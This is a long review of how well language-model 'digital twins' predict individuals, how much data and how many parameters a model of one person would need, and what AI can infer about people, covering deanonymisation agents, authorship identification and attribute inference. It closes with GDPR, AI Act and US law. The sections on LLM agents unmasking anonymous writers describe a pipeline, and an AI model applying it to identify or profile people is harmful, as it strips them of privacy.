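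The accuracy gap between cheaper models and their larger counterparts narrowed over the same period. GPT-4o mini was 6.8 points behind the full GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini was only 2.0 points behind its larger counterpart, and GPT-6 Luna 1.2. GPT-6 Luna was 68% accurate, slightly better than the full GPT-4o. Opus 5.5 was equally accurate at its medium and maximum reasoning settings, although it wrote about 12 times as much per response at the maximum.

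The choice of data about each person can matter far more than the choice of model. Switching models did not make Peng and colleagues' twins more accurate, and their average correlation across people was about 0.20. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reported much better results with three open models. The models predicted 500 people's answers to 183 held-out questions using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey with more than 900 answers per person in 2023 alone.

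The highest correlation across people was 0.590, from Qwen 3. The highest accuracy, on the scale that gives credit for near misses, was 78.8%, from Gemma 4. The held-out questions came from the same survey as the records, which probably explains most of the difference between these results and those of Peng and colleagues' twins. With the full record, all three models were more accurate when they received a person's past answers as a dialogue instead of a written summary. Step-by-step reasoning improved the ranking of people but did not change accuracy.

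Fine-tuning on the right data can also improve accuracy more than using a better general model. The fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model described earlier was 2.4 points more accurate on the General Social Survey than Opus 5.5 given the same kinds of record.

### How much data a pretrained model replaces

A gain of a few points is hard to value on its own. Gao, Han and Liang (2026) proposed a more practical unit, the equivalent sample size. It is the amount of data on a particular task that an ordinary statistical model would need to predict as well as a language model that has seen no data on that task. If e(n) is the error of a model trained on n people, and e_LLM is the language model's error, the equivalent sample size is the n* that solves

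e(n*) = e_LLM

Suppose the statistical model's error is 0.20 + 1/√n, where n is the number of people in its sample. It then needs 100 people to match a language model with an error of 0.30. If a better language model lowers the error to 0.25, the statistical model needs 400 people, and at 0.20 no finite sample is enough. When the language model's error is already close to 0.20, a small improvement in its accuracy can therefore replace a lot of data collection.

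Gao, Han and Liang applied the measure to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. They found that language models contained a lot of knowledge about some economic variables and much less about others. A single figure for how much data a model replaces would therefore be misleading.

In the earlier comparisons, the twins likewise predicted about as well as decision trees trained on between 75 and 200 people, depending on the study and the measure. A language model can therefore save a researcher from running a small survey on a new question. Once many people have answered that question, their answers can be more useful for prediction than the model's general knowledge. Decision trees trained on most of Park and colleagues' sample predicted better than the interview twins.

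## How much data and capacity would a near-complete model of one person need?

A near-complete model of a person would predict almost everything that person says or chooses, as accurately as the randomness in their behaviour allows. Nobody has built one, and no experiment shows how large it would have to be or how much data it would need. Any estimate is rough and depends on assumptions that could each be wrong by a factor of ten. A generous starting point is a model large enough to store everything a person does in 40 years.

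### What a general model already contains

Most of what a model needs to know to imitate someone is knowledge that other people share. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated that an average English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits of information about the language, most of it about the meanings of words and very little about grammar. Other English speakers have learned nearly the same things, and so has any large language model, which has also learned a great deal about jobs, families and manners.

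The remaining, personal part consists of the person's history, relationships, tastes and habits, and the ways that person differs from what a general model would predict.

### The size of a 40-year record

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from most of the past century and concludes that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, types two words a second. At five characters per word and about one bit per character (English is very predictable), that is 10 bits per second. In another example, a competitor studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Most of the other activities listed in the paper fall between 5 and 50 bits per second.

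The figure includes only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where the choice of key affects the text but the force of the keystroke does not. A model built to this standard could match a person's words and choices, but not their gait or tone of voice.

For someone who is awake 16 hours a day for 40 years, the total is

10 × 3,600 × 16 × 365.25 × 40 ≈ 8.4 billion bits

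or about one gigabyte. To convert this into parameters, we need to know how much a parameter can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models, some of them on random sequences of tokens. One random sequence gives no clue to another, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies with randomly chosen birthdays, universities and employers, and found a limit of 2 bits per parameter.

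At those rates, the 40-year record needs between 2.3 and 4.2 billion parameters. Centaur, the model of psychology experiments, has 70 billion.

Real training might store much less than 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and stored 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a further factor of 20. Both problems apply to a life record, because each event happens once and most days are routine. To reduce these losses, developers could rewrite each event in many different ways and label the useful parts. In the junk experiment, putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

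Measured capacity also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels. At that rate, storing the record would take about 11 billion parameters.

### Is the record bigger or smaller than the person?

The figure of 8.4 billion bits is too high for three reasons. People rarely perform at 10 bits per second for long, and Zheng and Meister think that only worst-case situations require it. Much of the information in people's behaviour also comes from outside them. For example, someone who has the manuscript a typist is copying can predict nearly all the keystrokes without knowing anything about the typist. Some of the remaining information is random, and a model doesn't need to store it.

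Because people have habits, the record can be compressed further. Song and colleagues estimated the entropy of a typical phone user's location at 0.8 bits per hour. If someone's habits stayed that regular for 40 years, a complete hourly list of the phone towers they were near would contain about 280,000 bits of information, or 35 kilobytes.

The figure could also be too low. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages. At 40 bits per second, the record would need 9 to 17 billion parameters. More importantly, a person has dispositions that they never display. Someone who has never been in a shipwreck would still react to one in a particular way, but no record of their behaviour contains that reaction.

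Another approach is to measure what people retain. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research did this in 1986. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many tests were multiple choice, so even vague memories counted. He estimated what people could have guessed without seeing the material, subtracted it, and divided the remainder by the study time. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, which would fit in 300 to 500 million parameters.

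Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten. It leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle and includes things that millions of people remember, such as the plots of films. Even so, it may be a better guide than the behavioural record, because a model with this much information would hold about as much of the person's past as the person remembers.

Estimates based on synapses, the connections between neurons, are far larger. The brain has around 10^14 synapses, and specifying the strength of each takes about 5 bits, for a total of 5 × 10^14 bits. Zheng and Meister call this a vast overestimate, since it assumes that every combination of strengths would make a working brain. They prefer to count the information that can enter the brain through genes and learning. The genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, and a person who learned at 10 bits per second, day and night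 for 100 years, would add less than 4 gigabytes.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) estimates model size from computation instead of storage. If the brain performs 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, and a model performs about 10 operations per parameter each time it runs, then a model needs 10^12 to 10^16 parameters to do one second of the brain's work in a single run. This is an upper bound on the parameters needed to match the brain at any task that takes a second or less, such as recognising a face or catching a ball, and most of these tasks probably need far fewer. People share nearly all of these abilities, so the bound is of little use for estimating how many parameters are needed for what is specific to one person.

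### How small could the personal part be?

The interviews in Park and colleagues' study were about 6,500 words each. At six characters per word, counting the space, and one bit per character, each interview contains 39,000 bits, or about 5 kilobytes. The 40-year record is more than 200,000 times as large. Even so, the interviews were enough to close half the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency on a familiar survey.

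If people differed only along a few dimensions, a modest questionnaire could capture nearly everything. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 50 independent traits and that a person answers 20 questions about each, 1,000 in all. If any two answers about the same trait correlate at 0.3 across people, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 20 answers a reliability of

20 × 0.3 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 0.90

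Each estimated trait would then correlate with its true level at about 0.95. For a trait that follows a bell curve, an estimate with reliability R carries ½ log2(1/(1 – R)) bits of information, which here is about 1.6. Storing the estimates for all 50 traits would therefore take only about 80 bits.

Real people are probably not like this. In the example, traits account for only 30% of the variation in any one answer, so even perfect knowledge of all 50 would predict a new answer with a correlation of no more than 0.55 (√0.3). No model could do better if the other 70% were noise, but when Park and colleagues' participants retook the survey, their answers correlated with their earlier ones at about 0.76. Much of what general traits miss may therefore be stable and specific to the question. Peng and colleagues' records also suggest this. More than 500 answers should have been enough to measure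 each person well on any small set of general traits, yet predictions for new questions correlated with the real answers at only 0.20.

| What the model stores | Information | Parameters, at 2 to 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 traits, each with a reliability of 0.90 | 80 bits | 22 to 40 |
| One two-hour interview | 39,000 bits | 11,000 to 20,000 |
| Landauer's estimate of lifetime memory | 10^9 bits | 0.3 to 0.5 billion |
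| 40 years of behaviour at 10 bits per second | 8.4 × 10^9 bits | 2.3 to 4.2 billion |
| A genome plus 100 years of non-stop learning | 4 × 10^10 bits | 11 to 20 billion |
| The strength of every synapse | 5 × 10^14 bits | 140 to 250 trillion |

A developer can use one shared model for all customers and add an adapter for each person to hold what is specific to them. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found that LoRA adapters, the most common type, store 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, nearly as much as ordinary models. An adapter with 40 million parameters, a realistic size for a shared model with seven billion, could therefore hold at least 80 million bits. That is enough for about 2,000 interviews, but only about 1% of the 40-year record.

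### Why storing a life is not the same as predicting one

Storage figures measure how much a model can repeat, not how well it can predict a new response. Morris and colleagues chose random sequences because memorising one does not help a model predict the next. When they trained models on real text, the models stored individual examples until their capacity was full, and only then began to replace them with general patterns. Tan and colleagues found that two training methods could reach the same accuracy at adding three-digit numbers even though one left the model storing about three times as much information about its particular training examples.

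A record also covers very few of the situations a person could face. If a decision depends on 30 yes-or-no features of the situation, such as whether the person is tired or whether a friend is watching, there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations. Someone who made one decision every waking minute for 40 years would make about 14 million decisions, so even if no situation recurred, the record would cover only 1.3% of the combinations. Predicting the rest requires assuming that similar situations lead to similar choices, and the measure of similarity usually comes from other people's behaviour.

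Different accounts of the same person can fit the record equally well. A man who has repaid every loan from his friends may be honest, or he may just care what his friends think of him. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until a friend forgets about a loan. More years of ordinary repayments won't show which explanation is right, however precisely the model stores each repayment.

Even a 40-year record would leave out many causes of behaviour, such as thoughts the person never voiced, and its older parts might no longer apply to them.

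### Two attempts to build one

In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) describe making a model of a living person from a very long prompt and then improving it with that person's corrections. They rank facts about the person by how well each predicts behaviour, with age, birthplace and native language near the top and the name of a school literature teacher near the bottom. The prompt begins with 100 to 500 core facts, followed by less important memories and samples of the person's chats.

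Turchin's own model used one file with about 300,000 tokens of facts and another with 800,000 tokens of memories, mostly from 15 years of diaries. At roughly four characters per token and one bit per character, the two files contain about half a megabyte of information, or 0.05% of the 40-year record. Turchin estimates that everything he could write down from memory would fill 10,000 pages, perhaps 4 megabytes. That is far below Landauer's figure, probably in part because people recognise much more than they can recall unprompted.

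After about a month of work, he judged the model to be 70% correct on facts about his life, 20% accurate in style and personality, and close to zero in its ability to produce original insights in his manner. These are his own ratings, made without held-out questions or a baseline, so they can't be compared with the test scores of digital twins. They suggest that facts are easier to reproduce than style or original insight. However, the model also made up some facts, including that he had been thinking about the risks of AI since the 1990s.

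*Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes a later model of a man who died in 2022. It was built from 4,000 pages of his messages, publications and other material, including his mother's memories of him. These came to about 3 million tokens, nearly three times as much as Turchin's files. Kiriluk could not correct the model, which often failed to use information it had been given and kept returning to his unfinished PhD.

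One reader in the online discussion of *Sideloading* refused to be modelled and worried that a copy might suffer. The reader also argued that the model's consent afterwards would be worthless, because whoever runs a model can easily make it consent.

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2026) describes a "guardian angel", a language model that would emulate one user's values and preferences so that it could work on the user's behalf and screen messages for scams. He doubts that a long prompt can do this, because even a context window of millions of tokens is too small for a lifetime's relevant text. (At four characters per token, the 40-year record would be about 2 billion tokens.) His model would instead keep training on the user's messages, writing and corrections as they arrive, which he expects to cost at least three times as much as ordinary use.

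Branwen thinks the personal part is small, and that the main differences between people, such as personality and moral values, take up "perhaps kilobits". His figure is much lower than Landauer's partly because he doesn't count a person's memories of their life as part of their identity. A model that met his standard might predict a woman's politics and taste in poetry but not where she went to school.

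He also expects well-chosen questions to be much more useful than logs of daily life, since most days are alike. In the ideal case, each yes-or-no question halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 questions can pick out one in a million. People answer inconsistently, however, which increases the number of questions needed. If one answer in ten is a slip, even a perfectly chosen question yields at most 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits, so collecting one kilobit takes about 1,900 questions. At 15 seconds each, they would take only about eight hours.

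The evidence for the proposal is thin. Branwen's main argument against existing chatbots is his impression that GPT-5.5 Pro imitates him worse than GPT-3 did in 2020, although the newer model is far more capable and has access to millions more tokens of his writing. He blames the training that turns a model into an assistant, and Binz and colleagues' results give some support to this explanation. For the summer of 2026, he planned to fine-tune a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on about a gigabyte of his text and test how well it predicted recent comments excluded from its training data, but the essay reports no results. At one bit per character, a gigabyte of text holds about 10^9 bits, the same as Landauer's estimate for a lifetime of memory. Few people have written that much, and even if the model predicts the wording of Branwen's comments, it may not predict his decisions.

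### The scarce resource

Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, 4.2 billion parameters take up 8.4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A good model of a person may well also need a very large general model to reason about unfamiliar situations, but millions of users can share that model and its cost.

Informative data about the person is much harder to get, and how hard depends on the size of the personal part. If Branwen is right that this part is only kilobits, a few days of good questions would be enough. If it is closer to Landauer's 10^9 bits, no interview could collect it, because a person who talked or typed at 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day would need almost five years to convey that much. Only passive recording could gather it, and that mostly captures the same routines.

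The measured benefits of personal data don't fit either extreme neatly. Two hours of interview improve predictions a lot on familiar subjects, which is consistent with a person being describable in kilobits, but 500 answers improved them little on unfamiliar ones. The most valuable data would show how someone responds to situations that are rare in their life, and those data are the hardest to obtain, whether by recording or by asking questions. A recording can capture the response only if the situation occurs, and a question about an imagined bereavement yields only the person's guess about how they would react.

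## What can be inferred about people without their telling, and what protects them?

An organisation can sometimes infer a fact that a person has not disclosed. Suppose 10,000 customers tell a supermarket chain whether they have diabetes. The chain finds which purchases are associated with the condition, then uses a woman's shopping records to estimate how likely she is to have it, even though she never answered the question.

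Predicting something a person hasn't disclosed requires a pattern, usually learned from other people, and some clue about that person. A model that predicts sexual orientation from Facebook likes, for example, applies a pattern found in other users to the person's own likes. Declining to state one's orientation doesn't prevent the prediction, because the pattern and the likes are still available.

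AI agents can also combine clues from several places. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, give the example of a student who posts an email accepting her "first paper" at a security conference, with her name covered. Another post mentions food near campus, and the site displays her city, which has only one university. The conference publishes a list of papers with their authors and affiliations, so an agent can find her name. The researchers' own agent, starting from little more than a name and an employer or university, built profiles that were over 90% accurate in ten minutes for under $3 each. (An accurate profile may still be far from complete.)

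### Predicting someone from their contacts

Other people's posts can also reveal information about a person. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, collected about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most. They estimated the entropy of each user's next word and converted it into a maximum accuracy with Fano's inequality, as Song and colleagues did for phone locations. The maximum accuracy was about 53% using a user's own past posts, and the same using only the posts of eight or nine contacts.

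The researchers then extrapolated to an unlimited number of contacts and estimated that accuracy could reach at most 60.8% without the user's own posts and 64.0% with them. They concluded that if someone deletes their account but their contacts stay, a platform could keep about 95% of the achievable accuracy in predicting that person.

The 95% figure overstates how much friends reveal, because many words are predictable from ordinary English and the day's news. When the researchers replaced the contacts with strangers, the ceiling was still 51.2%. Real contacts therefore supplied 9.6 of the remaining 12.8 points, or 75%. That share is still large, but it refers to a theoretical limit on predicting words. The researchers did not predict the users' actual posts, let alone their health or politics. They also chose the contacts from the user's own mentions. A platform would not have these for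 someone who never joined, so it would have to identify her friends in some other way, such as from address books that they upload.

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a later study of nearly 6,000 Twitter users. People who visited the same places as a user, but had no social tie to them, also provided predictive information about that user. Friends were generally more informative, but a large group of non-friends could sometimes provide more information than a few friends.

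### Putting names back on anonymous data

Organisations often remove names before sharing data, but a few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, found that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. With about 29,000 possible birth dates for people under 80, two sexes and some 30,000 American postcodes, there are about 1.75 billion combinations, several for every American.

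Locations are just as distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which placed each phone near an antenna at a given hour. Four of these points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only as about the tenth root of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would still leave 79% as many people unique (10^–0.1). To attach a name to a record, someone would have to know where its owner was on four occasions, for example from dated photographs.

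Identifying people from their writing used to take a skilled investigator. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the work. A language model extracts facts about the writer, a search finds similar profiles, and a model compares the best candidates. The system names someone only if its confidence score is high enough. It was used to link accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. When the system was set so that 99% of the names it gave were right, search alone found 4.4% of the matches, and search with the comparison step found 45.1%.

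In a separate test, an AI agent with web access named 226 of 338 Hacker News users correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had all publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, but the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who try to stay anonymous would be harder to find. A more realistic test used partly redacted interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists it was tested on, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct.

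Some models can identify a writer from a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this without giving the models web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When its stated confidence was 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

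A model's ability to identify who wrote a text seems to depend on how much of the author's other writing was in its training data. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author for fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing, and for none of 91 stories by unknown authors. The risk therefore falls mainly on people who have written a lot online, and they can do little about it. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from existing models, and having an AI rewrite a text only partly disguises its author.

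### Inferring facts about a stranger

A model may infer a good deal about a writer it can't name. One Reddit user complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where this unusual manoeuvre is common. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) report this example in *Beyond Memorization*. They tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles to see how well they could infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at a hundredth of the cost of human labour. Commercial anonymisation tools didn't prevent such inferences, because they left in clues such as regional slang.

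The 85% applies only to facts that human readers had already found in the profiles. The researchers labelled 1,184 of a possible 4,160 attributes (eight for each of 520 profiles), and they drew the comments from forums where people were likely to reveal such things. The test is good evidence that models can do an investigator's work cheaply, but it doesn't show that a typical profile reveals all eight attributes.

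Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, could check the answers better because their participants reported their own details. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which users explicitly described themselves, they asked Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket. The F1 scores, averaged across groups in proportion to their size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information about country and gender.

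The country score may be too high. The filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, not country, so a question about restaurants in Lagos could have passed through it.

For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google searches and YouTube histories. Searches were better for inferring religion and income, while conversations with ChatGPT were better for age, education and voting preference. A company that held both could therefore learn more than from either alone.

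Even one conversation can reveal a lot about someone if the subject is personal. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from a single exchange, covering the person's demographic, economic and clinical circumstances.

### Wrong predictions do harm too

Zaman and Garimella found that Llama relied heavily on stereotypes. It associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. As a result, it misclassified half of the women as men and placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over.

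People who fit the model's stereotypes lose some of their privacy, while people who don't may see the wrong job advertisements or receive the wrong advice. A more accurate model would make fewer of these mistakes, but the people it now gets wrong would lose privacy too.

A model's confidence doesn't always show which of its predictions are wrong. Fable 5.2's confidence was a useful guide to whether it had named the right author, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six frontier models that misjudged an author's age. Their confidence didn't match their accuracy, and they didn't correct the mistake when they explained their reasoning.

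Acting on a weak prediction can do more harm than making it. The best entries in the Fragile Families Challenge explained only about 5% of the variation in evictions. A landlord who used such a model to reject applicants would turn away many who would have paid their rent, and would never find out, because they would live somewhere else. The applicants would also have trouble proving the mistake, because a prediction about next year is harder to disprove than a record of a debt that isn't theirs.

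### Consent, reasonable inferences and predictive privacy

The traditional view is that people should control their own data. An organisation should explain what data it wants and why, and each person should be free to refuse. But the woman in the supermarket example may have agreed to a loyalty card without imagining that her shopping could reveal an illness. Other customers made the inference possible by answering the health question, and she had no say in their decision.

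Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and technology, proposed adding protection at the point where a company draws a conclusion. Their paper *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) covers high-risk inferences. These are inferences that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify three things:

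- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. Under this proposal, the supermarket's estimate could be accurate and still be unacceptable for uses such as setting insurance premiums, whereas a statistical test alone would permit any inference that was accurate enough. But someone has to decide what is acceptable, and people can challenge only the inferences they know about.

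The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff considers individual rights too narrow a protection. In *Predictive Privacy* (2021), he argues that using many other people's data to predict sensitive information about a person or group violates privacy if it is done against the will or without the knowledge of that person or group, and the predictions lead to decisions that affect anyone's wellbeing or freedom. On this view, the consent of the supermarket's 10,000 volunteers is not enough, because their answers expose everyone who shops there. Mühlhoff argues that regulation should target the power to make such predictions, including the trained model itself.

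A collective rule could also block useful predictions. The same model might identify people with undiagnosed diabetes who would be glad to know. Mühlhoff's definition allows this if the supermarket openly offers the check and customers choose to take it, but a regulator would still have to control what else the company did with the model.

Controlling one's own data still gives some protection. Park and colleagues' digital twins gained little from demographics alone, even after training on other participants' answers. Models can learn patterns from other people's data, but a person who withholds a detailed record of herself can still make herself much harder to predict on most subjects. She has less protection where a single clue is highly informative, as "hook turn" was.

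### What the law covers

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's AI Act also bans certain uses of AI, and California and Colorado have their own rules on automated decisions. Many of these rules apply to collecting data or using a prediction, and only some apply to the inference itself.

| Rule | Does it reach the inference? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
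| GDPR on sensitive data | Yes, even if the inference is wrong | The data must relate to an identifiable person |
| GDPR on automated decisions | Only if a significant decision depends on it | Real human involvement can take a decision outside the rule |
| AI Act bans | Yes, for a few kinds | Mostly biometric data, workplaces, schools and crime |
| California's definition of personal information | Yes, if it helps to build a profile | Smaller businesses are exempt |
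| California on automated decisions, from 2027 | Only its use in significant decisions | Real human involvement takes a decision outside the rule |
| Colorado on automated decisions, from 2027 | Only its use in consequential decisions | People can't have predictions corrected |

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, so an inference about a known customer is normally personal data. But in *YS* (2014), it held that the legal analysis of an application for a residence permit was not personal data. The Court said the right of access lets people check the facts about them, not the reasoning. Wachter and Mittelstadt drew on such rulings to argue that the law protects people's data much better than it protects them from inferences.

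The Court has since gone further on sensitive data, which includes health, religion and sexual orientation. Companies can process such data only under narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court held that publishing the name of an official's partner counts as processing sensitive data because it could indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case against Meta, it applied the rule even if the revealed information is wrong and the company isn't seeking it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that medicine orders from an online pharmacy are health data, even though customers may be buying for someone else. On this reading, the supermarket's estimate of diabetes is also sensitive data.

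Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by specific laws or made with the person's explicit consent. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculate the score and the bank decides.

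In a 2025 case, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims that its method is a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

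The GDPR regulates patterns less, because a statistical rule learned from anonymous data relates to no particular person until someone applies it. The Court also held in 2025 that data with names replaced by codes might not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. Fewer recipients can honestly claim this when an agent can identify people for a few dollars, as in Lermen and colleagues' results.

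The EU is still considering changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the package as an attempt to reduce the cost of complying with the GDPR, the AI Act and other rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would weaken Article 22, which is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change and a proposed new definition of personal data.

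On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the Digital Omnibus. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, where *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb, counted more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. Until they agree on a text, the existing GDPR still applies.

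Some of the AI Act's bans, which took effect in February 2025, target inferences. They prohibit AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that use biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The Commission's guidelines limit the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The Act also bans AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Its ban on social scoring covers scores based on inferred or predicted characteristics, but only if the scores lead to bad treatment that is unjustified or in an unrelated context. None of these bans would stop a chatbot company from inferring a user's religion from written messages, although the GDPR might.

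California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to see these inferences, including those a company generated itself. In September 2026 CalPrivacy announced that the state had also strengthened people's deletion rights (*California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*). Deleting one customer's record removes data that could be used to infer things about her, but it hardly changes a pattern learned from thousands of others.

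Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the rules on automated decisions that start in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. California's rules apply when a system substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A business must notify the person affected in advance and, on request, explain how the system used the person's information and what it produced. It must usually offer a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. These duties don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers the other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

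Colorado's law also covers systems that only assist a decision, as long as they materially influence it. After a bad outcome, people can ask to correct inaccurate data about themselves, but not opinions, predictions or scores, which Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted people to be able to challenge.

### How much of a history does a recommender need?

The GDPR also requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, tested what this could mean for systems that recommend films and music. For each user, they looked for the smallest part I of the history H that kept a chosen share η of the original quality:

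minimise |I| subject to R(I) / R(H) ≥ η

Here |I| is the number of items kept and R measures how well the system ranks new items for that user. One method starts with the full history and repeatedly removes the item that matters least, until any further removal would break the limit. Others start with no items and add the most useful ones. The table shows the smallest share of the data that any of these methods kept, for two models that recommend items related to those in the user's history.

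| Dataset | EASE, 98% of quality | ItemKNN, 98% of quality | EASE, full quality | ItemKNN, full quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 49.3% | 27.0% | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| MovieLens | 60.8% | 15.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Million Song Dataset | 67.3% | 49.1% | 97.8% | 88.2% |

A company that accepts a 2% loss of quality can drop between a third and five-sixths of the data, but it can drop almost none if it accepts no loss. The law doesn't specify how much loss is acceptable, so the company's choice largely determines how much data is "necessary".

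EASE is more accurate than ItemKNN. On Netflix, it scored 0.375 on the ranking measure with half of the data, while ItemKNN scored 0.324 with all of it. Long histories contain more redundancy. To reach 99% of full quality, EASE needed 78% of the data for Netflix users with fewer than 88 items, but only 46% for those with 352 or more.

This would be awkward to put into practice, because the company must already hold a user's full history to work out what it can delete, and for the longest Netflix histories the removal method ran the model about 60,000 times per user. The study also covers only the data that a trained model uses to make recommendations, not the data used to train it.

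Reducing the data probably protects privacy less than the size of the reduction suggests. The methods keep the most informative items, so the remaining data predict a person's tastes almost as well as the full list. A leak would expose fewer films, but anyone who obtained them could still infer much of what the full list would have revealed.

### Companies that sell simulated people

Some companies now sell predictions of how people would respond. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the industry, describes Simile, one of the best known. Simile was founded by Joon Sung Park and other researchers behind the interview twins, and investors value it at $2 billion. It builds detailed models of individuals from in-depth interviews. It created 400,000 digital twins for CVS, an American pharmacy chain, to study how to get people to take their medicines as prescribed. Two-hour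 interviews with that many people would take 800,000 hours, so many of these twins may be based on shorter interviews or other data.

Aaru, valued at nearly $1 billion, quickly simulates whole populations, mainly from public and licensed data. Its customers include McDonald's and the consultancy EY. Aaru simulated a complex EY survey in a day, and the results closely matched the original, but its prediction of the 2024 American election was wrong.

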